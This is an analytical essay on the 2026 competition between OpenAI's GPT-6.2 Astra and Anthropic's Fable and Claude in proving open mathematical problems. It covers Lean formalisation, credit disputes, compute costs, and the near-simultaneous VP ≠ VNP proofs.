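Models that tie on the index can still differ widely in practice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. This was not a mathematics test, so it doesn't show which model is better at proofs.

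Astra and Fable scored almost the same on Autoform-Hard, a Vals AI test of 56 research-level tasks in which a model must translate known mathematics into Lean. Faisal (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 49 tasks, while Fable 5.2 and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol completed 48 each. A difference of one task is too small to rank them.

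The task that only GPT-6.2 Astra completed was to prove in Lean a theorem that Agata Smoktunowicz published in 2006. It concerns graded algebras, which are algebraic systems built up in layers. The number that measures how fast such an algebra grows can never lie strictly between 2 and 3. GPT-6.2 Astra got stuck translating the published proof into Lean, so it found another proof that avoided three theorems missing from Lean. The difficulty of translating proofs into Lean may also have lowered the scores on FrontierMath Erdős. The newer models' high scores suggest that this difficulty has become less serious, although translating a known theorem is still easier than discovering and translating a new one within the same budget.

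Fable's new price would also affect a repeat of Epoch's test. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*), so $300 buys up to 7.5 million. At GPT-6 Astra's launch price of $50, it bought six million. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results with fewer output tokens. Both new models could solve more of Bloom's problems for $300, partly because they can work for longer on that budget.

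## How the exchange was read as a contest between OpenAI and Anthropic

People were treating AI mathematics as a contest between two companies before Alpöge posted anything about the ten problems. On 1 August Willison (2026) reminded readers that Anthropic had spent $100,000 a few days earlier on finding cryptographic weaknesses with Claude, and added, "Now it's OpenAI's turn to flex." The next day Marcus told his followers on X that OpenAI's PR department had "suckered" them again. Much of the argument that followed conflated who published first, who could have solved the problems first, and whose model is stronger.

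### Had OpenAI's lead lasted a day?

The "24 hours" in AI Breakfast's headline about half of the proofs is roughly how long Fable ran, though the headline makes it sound like the time Anthropic needed to catch up. There is no sign that Anthropic changed the model that weekend, so if Fable could prove the five theorems on 2 August, it could presumably have proved them on 31 July, given the same prompts. OpenAI's lead on those problems was knowing that they could be solved. Alpöge has never reported an outcome for the other five, and OpenAI's lead on them may have been much longer than a day.

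The publication date is also a poor guide to when Astra found its proofs. Yuen recalled on 2 August that Lijie Chen had sent him a write-up of the quantum result a couple of days earlier. So OpenAI had that proof before it announced anything, and preparing ten manuscripts and their Lean files must have taken some time.

Another common reaction was that OpenAI had still published first, and that this is what counts. That is right for credit, because mathematicians normally credit whoever first publishes a complete proof, and MathWorld names OpenAI for Ehrhart's conjecture. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript against Connes's conjecture five days before OpenAI's announcement, but that did not change who was first in public. However, the convention does not determine whose model is better. It also favours whoever spends the least time writing up, which became a serious problem in September.

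The X user IA Latinoamérica asked Alpöge why he didn't run Fable on unsolved problems, and what the point of the exercise was. One answer is that a solved problem makes a better test. If a model fails on an open problem, the problem may be out of reach for every existing model, whereas Alpöge would have learned something about Fable if it had failed on Ehrhart's conjecture in August. Anthropic's staff were also already working on open problems. Fable had found the Jacobian counterexample two weeks earlier, and the decisive steps of the zeta-function run came in the two days after Alpöge's posts.

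The user's question has become harder to answer since then. Mathematicians could have learned from five new proofs, but only the paper on Connes's conjecture seems to be public, and even its connection to Fable is an inference.

### What a second proof adds

Some people welcomed the repeat as independent confirmation. It adds little to OpenAI's Lean certificates as a check on whether the theorems are true. But a second solver who starts from the problem in ordinary language can help reveal a mismatch between the problem and its formal statement, if people can read the second proof.

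Mathematicians usually value a second proof for its argument. Lamzouri's proof about the zeta function is useful because it is simpler than Claude's, and Song's proof on the closest vector problem because it gives a larger exponent than Astra's. A different proof can also show which parts of an argument are essential. If Fable controlled the errors in repeated quantum games differently from Astra, comparing the two methods might have helped Yuen understand why anyone would try Astra's approach.

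When two proofs use the same argument, as on Ehrhart's conjecture, the match mainly suggests that earlier papers had prepared the way for it. Similarly, Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved the prime number theorem independently in 1896, decades after Riemann laid out the strategy. The inference is a little weaker for two language models, since they have learned from much the same texts and may share habits as well as sources.

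A second model that solves a problem is also evidence of overhang if it existed before the first solution was published. Both Fable and the Mythos model that Douglas described after the unit-distance result in May existed before OpenAI published the solutions they repeated. But neither repeat can show how soon anyone would have chosen those problems without OpenAI's announcements.

### The dispute over credit

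While some readers compared scores, mathematicians recognised other people's ideas in OpenAI's manuscript. Astra's result on sphere packing depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016, but the manuscript presented that argument as new. Miller, the harshest critic, told Scientific American that OpenAI was deliberately "running roughshod over the work of others" and that this pointed to research misconduct.

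The other complaint concerned the papers from 2016 and 2019 behind Astra's proof about non-sofic groups. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, said the result had stunned him until he examined it as he would a human's paper. He objected mainly to the announcement. OpenAI had told the public that there had been no progress on the question for a decade, but the two papers showed that there had been. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the manuscript, and he blamed a "big PR machine" that focused more on sounding impressive.

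Fournier-Facio's explanation is more convincing than a deliberate plan to take credit. A language model can use an idea without any record of where it came from, and the people who prepared the manuscript had eight fields to cover. But OpenAI had been warned. After the unit-distance result in May, a mathematician told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the proof contained ideas very similar to uncredited ones in the literature. She said this would be "professional malpractice" from a person who knew those papers. By August, OpenAI should have made a thorough search for earlier work routine.

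OpenAI responded to Scientific American that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. It also changed the announcement:

| | Original page | Revised page |
|---|---|---|
| History of the problems | "no progress on the main result for at least a decade" | "long-standing" |
| What Astra achieved | New results on all ten | Each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on" a problem |
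| List of the ten results | One line each | Apparently unchanged |
| Cost | Roughly $2,000 in tokens | Unchanged |

The new sentence is accurate, but the revised page doesn't name the papers that caused the complaint or mention that the wording has changed. It still begins its account of the results with "Today", so someone who opens it now would think it was the original text of 1 August.

Neither disputed result is among Alpöge's five, so the charge of plagiarism doesn't apply to the theorems Fable is supposed to have proved. But this doesn't show that Anthropic's model behaved better. Nobody can check how Fable's proofs treat earlier work without seeing them, and Anthropic had to correct the history in its own zeta-function paper less than two weeks later.

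### What the companies had to gain

OpenAI's announcement opens with an offer of free access to its best ChatGPT models for 100,000 scientists and mathematicians before presenting the ten results, so the theorems also served as advertising. Anthropic makes the same connection between mathematics and the rest of science. Tom Brown, one of its founders, told a summit in late August that within twelve months models "could be once-in-a-generation scientists for key scientific fields", as Axios reported. Famous open problems make good advertising because customers who can't follow a proof can still understand that nobody had solved the problem before.

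These motives explain why OpenAI might have left out its failures and a comparison with Sol, but they don't affect whether the theorems are true. Alpöge also had an interest in making a competitor's new model look ordinary. But a mathematician's enthusiasm over a weekend explains his posts better than a marketing plan does, because Anthropic would hardly have stayed silent about a planned campaign and not followed up on the promised files.

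### September: OpenAI hears a rumour

On 7 August Claude began to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. This was Anthropic's next large project after the five problems, and it was not a race. Andrew Wiles had completed the proof in the 1990s, so the project tested whether a model could write out an enormous known argument without gaps. As in Alpöge's test, someone else had already found the answer. But this project produced a formal proof that a computer could check, so readers didn't have to rely on an employee's description of a run.

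The exchange in September was much more hostile. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the velocity grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's model proved that it can if a smooth external force acts on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

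OpenAI used far more computing than it had in August, when Noam Brown said the company hadn't spent much on each problem and could push the computing much further. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), about 10,000 agents now worked at the same time, exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens in 88 hours. At Sol's rates, those tokens would cost $3.9 million, nearly 2,000 times what OpenAI said it had cost to find all ten August proofs.

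OpenAI explained that it had begun on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved. It took the rumours as a sign that the prize problems deserved a serious attempt, and tried several of them with its new model. The roles had been reversed in August, when Alpöge knew which problems to try because OpenAI had published a list. The rumours contained much less information than the list, since a solver could learn nothing from them about the method, but they were enough to justify a very large search.

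Alpöge himself was on the other side of this exchange. For about a year he had worked privately with Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, using Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other models. Neither man's employer officially backed the project. They built on research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa into how external forces can make a fluid break down. By Buckmaster's account, the collaboration went as follows:

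- 15 August: the two obtain key results on the Euler and Boussinesq equations, which are close relatives of Navier–Stokes.
- 22 August: Lean accepts the first of their AI-generated proofs. They start turning difficult machine-written arguments into papers that people can read.
- 3 September: Buckmaster hears that news of their progress has reached OpenAI and contacts a mathematician there. OpenAI asks for details and offers computing resources.
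- 6 September: he speaks with OpenAI researchers, a day after OpenAI's agents, by the company's account, reached their result.

Buckmaster also alleges that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible joint paper because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. The Pioneer notes that the participants' accounts of these private conversations differ. Axios raised the wider question of whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools for unpublished work. OpenAI says it acted on rumours, which wouldn't require it to have seen anything that Buckmaster and Alpöge typed into Codex. But even by that account, news of private research prompted a competitor with vastly more computing power to start on the same problem.

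The rule that the first to publish gets the credit worked badly here. By Buckmaster's dates, he and Alpöge had a machine-checked proof of one of the related results more than two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, and they spent those weeks making their work readable. Yuen had complained in August that OpenAI's manuscript was hard to understand, and a company that fears losing a race has little reason to take the time to make its work clearer.

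Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration on 11 September warning that competition among AI companies could damage the field. The signatories included Tao, Maryna Viazovska and Manjul Bhargava, who had supervised Alpöge's doctorate.

### October: the missing denominator

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, answered one of the main complaints about August, because this time the number of attempts was public. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 major open problems, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026). The release contained 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

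That is a success rate of about 9%, including partial results. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 234, or just under 6% of those it tried. At the 9% rate, ten successes in August would have taken about 108 attempts, but this is only a rough guide to the actual number because the October model and problems were different. OpenAI also released prompts this time, though only for ten of the proofs.

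The old problems remained. Leech and colleagues report that only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate and that 14 proofs needed repairs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Three out of 722 is a low rate, but readers had no easy way to know in advance which ones would be withdrawn.

The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that the release included a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which stood out among the results. This weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis rules out zeros of the zeta function only in a strip along the edge of the region where they could otherwise lie. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said of the release that if a human had done this, "it would be an instant Fields Medal".

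Nobody at Anthropic seems to have responded by saying how many of the 372 Fable could solve. Leech and colleagues link to a post by Alpöge for the suggestion that 6 October was perhaps the biggest day in the history of mathematics. Other people had no interest in the score. Willison (2026) reposted a comment by Jake Boggan, who had worked on Barnette's conjecture on and off for 24 years and then saw its proof on OpenAI's list. Boggan wrote that it made him "sad in a far-off way", like news of an ex-girlfriend's sudden death.

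### November: the Riemann hypothesis and the share listing

Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on Friday 20 November, in a note on his personal website. The evidence was very different from that for the five problems. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpöge released millions of lines of Lean code with the note. He had no conventional paper yet, because the proof was more than 250,000 pages long. The Lean files let others check the proof long before anyone could have read it.

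The work was also much less autonomous than the August runs. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he led Claude towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He credits the proof to both of them. He claimed to have given the model no mathematical help in the August runs.

Counting the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis as a point for Anthropic overlooks OpenAI's part in it. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result about "Stepanov determinants" that OpenAI had announced on 6 October, and it ends with the proof 41 days later. He describes the final argument as a descendant of Stepanov's method, which comes from a related area of number theory. In August, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used OpenAI's list of problems to test his company's model. This time he used OpenAI's mathematics to prove something new,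 as mathematicians normally do with one another's papers.

The date also raised suspicions. Anthropic had just held its initial public offering, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) calls record-breaking, and proving a famous theorem could help the share price. Alpöge had written to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the Sunday night before to ask about making the claim public. He called the timing "horrible" but said that he "just could not live" if he waited longer.

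A company that wanted to use the proof to sell shares would have announced it before the sale. US securities rules also restrict what a company may say around an offering, which may be why Alpöge thought the timing was bad and asked first. His account fits a researcher desperate to publish and an employer with reasons to be careful. It doesn't rule out that Anthropic welcomed the effect, and he did consult the chief executive. There is no comparable evidence that anyone at Anthropic approved the August posts in advance.

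The million-dollar prize also complicates treating these results as company victories. Clay Institute president Martin Bridson told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI, and in early December the institute had not decided who would receive the money, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

### Two proofs that VP ≠ VNP

The closest parallel to August came on 23 November, when both companies published proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture within hours of each other. The conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It implies that no circuit of polynomial size can compute the permanent, so the proofs superseded Astra's bounds for problem 5.

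Anthropic's proof came from an internal research version of Claude, which also wrote the paper and the Lean version, according to 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026). The paper names Claude as its only author. OpenAI's proof came from an internal model that the company doesn't identify, according to WATTBA's *Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP* (2026). So neither result can be attributed to Fable or to the released version of Astra. The two releases were 3 hours and 47 minutes apart by the times in 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), but more than five hours apart according to WATTBA.

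| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 70 pages | 30 pages |
| Lean code | About 73,000 lines | About 440,000 lines |
| Minimum circuit size | exp(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3)) | exp(*c* (log *n*)^(5/4)) |
| Circuits that only approximate the permanent | In the paper and in Lean | In the paper only |

*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) compares the two bounds, which are easier to read as powers of *n*. Anthropic's is *n* raised to *c* times the cube root of log *n*, and OpenAI's is *n* raised to *c* times the fourth root, where *c* is a positive constant that may differ between the two proofs. Both exponents grow without limit, so both bounds eventually pass every fixed power of *n*, which is all the conjecture requires. If *c* is 1 in both bounds and log *n* is 4,096, which makes *n* a 1,779-digit number, the exponents are 16 and 8. Anthropic's theorem is therefore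 stronger for large *n*, but both bounds are far below the size of the best known circuits, which is roughly 2ⁿ.

Anyone can read both papers, see that one bound is larger, and check which claims each Lean file covers. Readers could not check the August comparison this way. 张 reports that the proofs share some ideas and differ at several key steps. Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told New Scientist that the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

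The order of publication is again a poor guide to the order of discovery. OpenAI's change log dates its result to 6 November, 17 days before the company published it. The date is OpenAI's own, but there are good reasons to believe the proof existed before Anthropic's appeared. Producing 440,000 lines of working Lean in four hours would be remarkable even for a large team of agents, and a model that had copied Anthropic's argument would probably have reached Anthropic's stronger bound. OpenAI has left it to the mathematicians to decide who was first.

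If OpenAI already had the proof on 6 November, it is unlikely to have published within hours of Anthropic by coincidence. The most natural explanation is that Anthropic's release made further waiting pointless, in which case the four-hour gap is the time OpenAI took to react. This is the clearest evidence in the sequence that the companies time their announcements with each other in mind.

The two efforts were also not fully independent. WATTBA notes that OpenAI's manuscript cites an October result by Claude for one of its methods. Alpöge and Claude had themselves started from an OpenAI result when they set out to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Alpöge had taken care to keep OpenAI's proofs away from Fable. By November, both companies were building on each other's papers within weeks, which is good for mathematics but makes it steadily harder to credit a theorem to one company.
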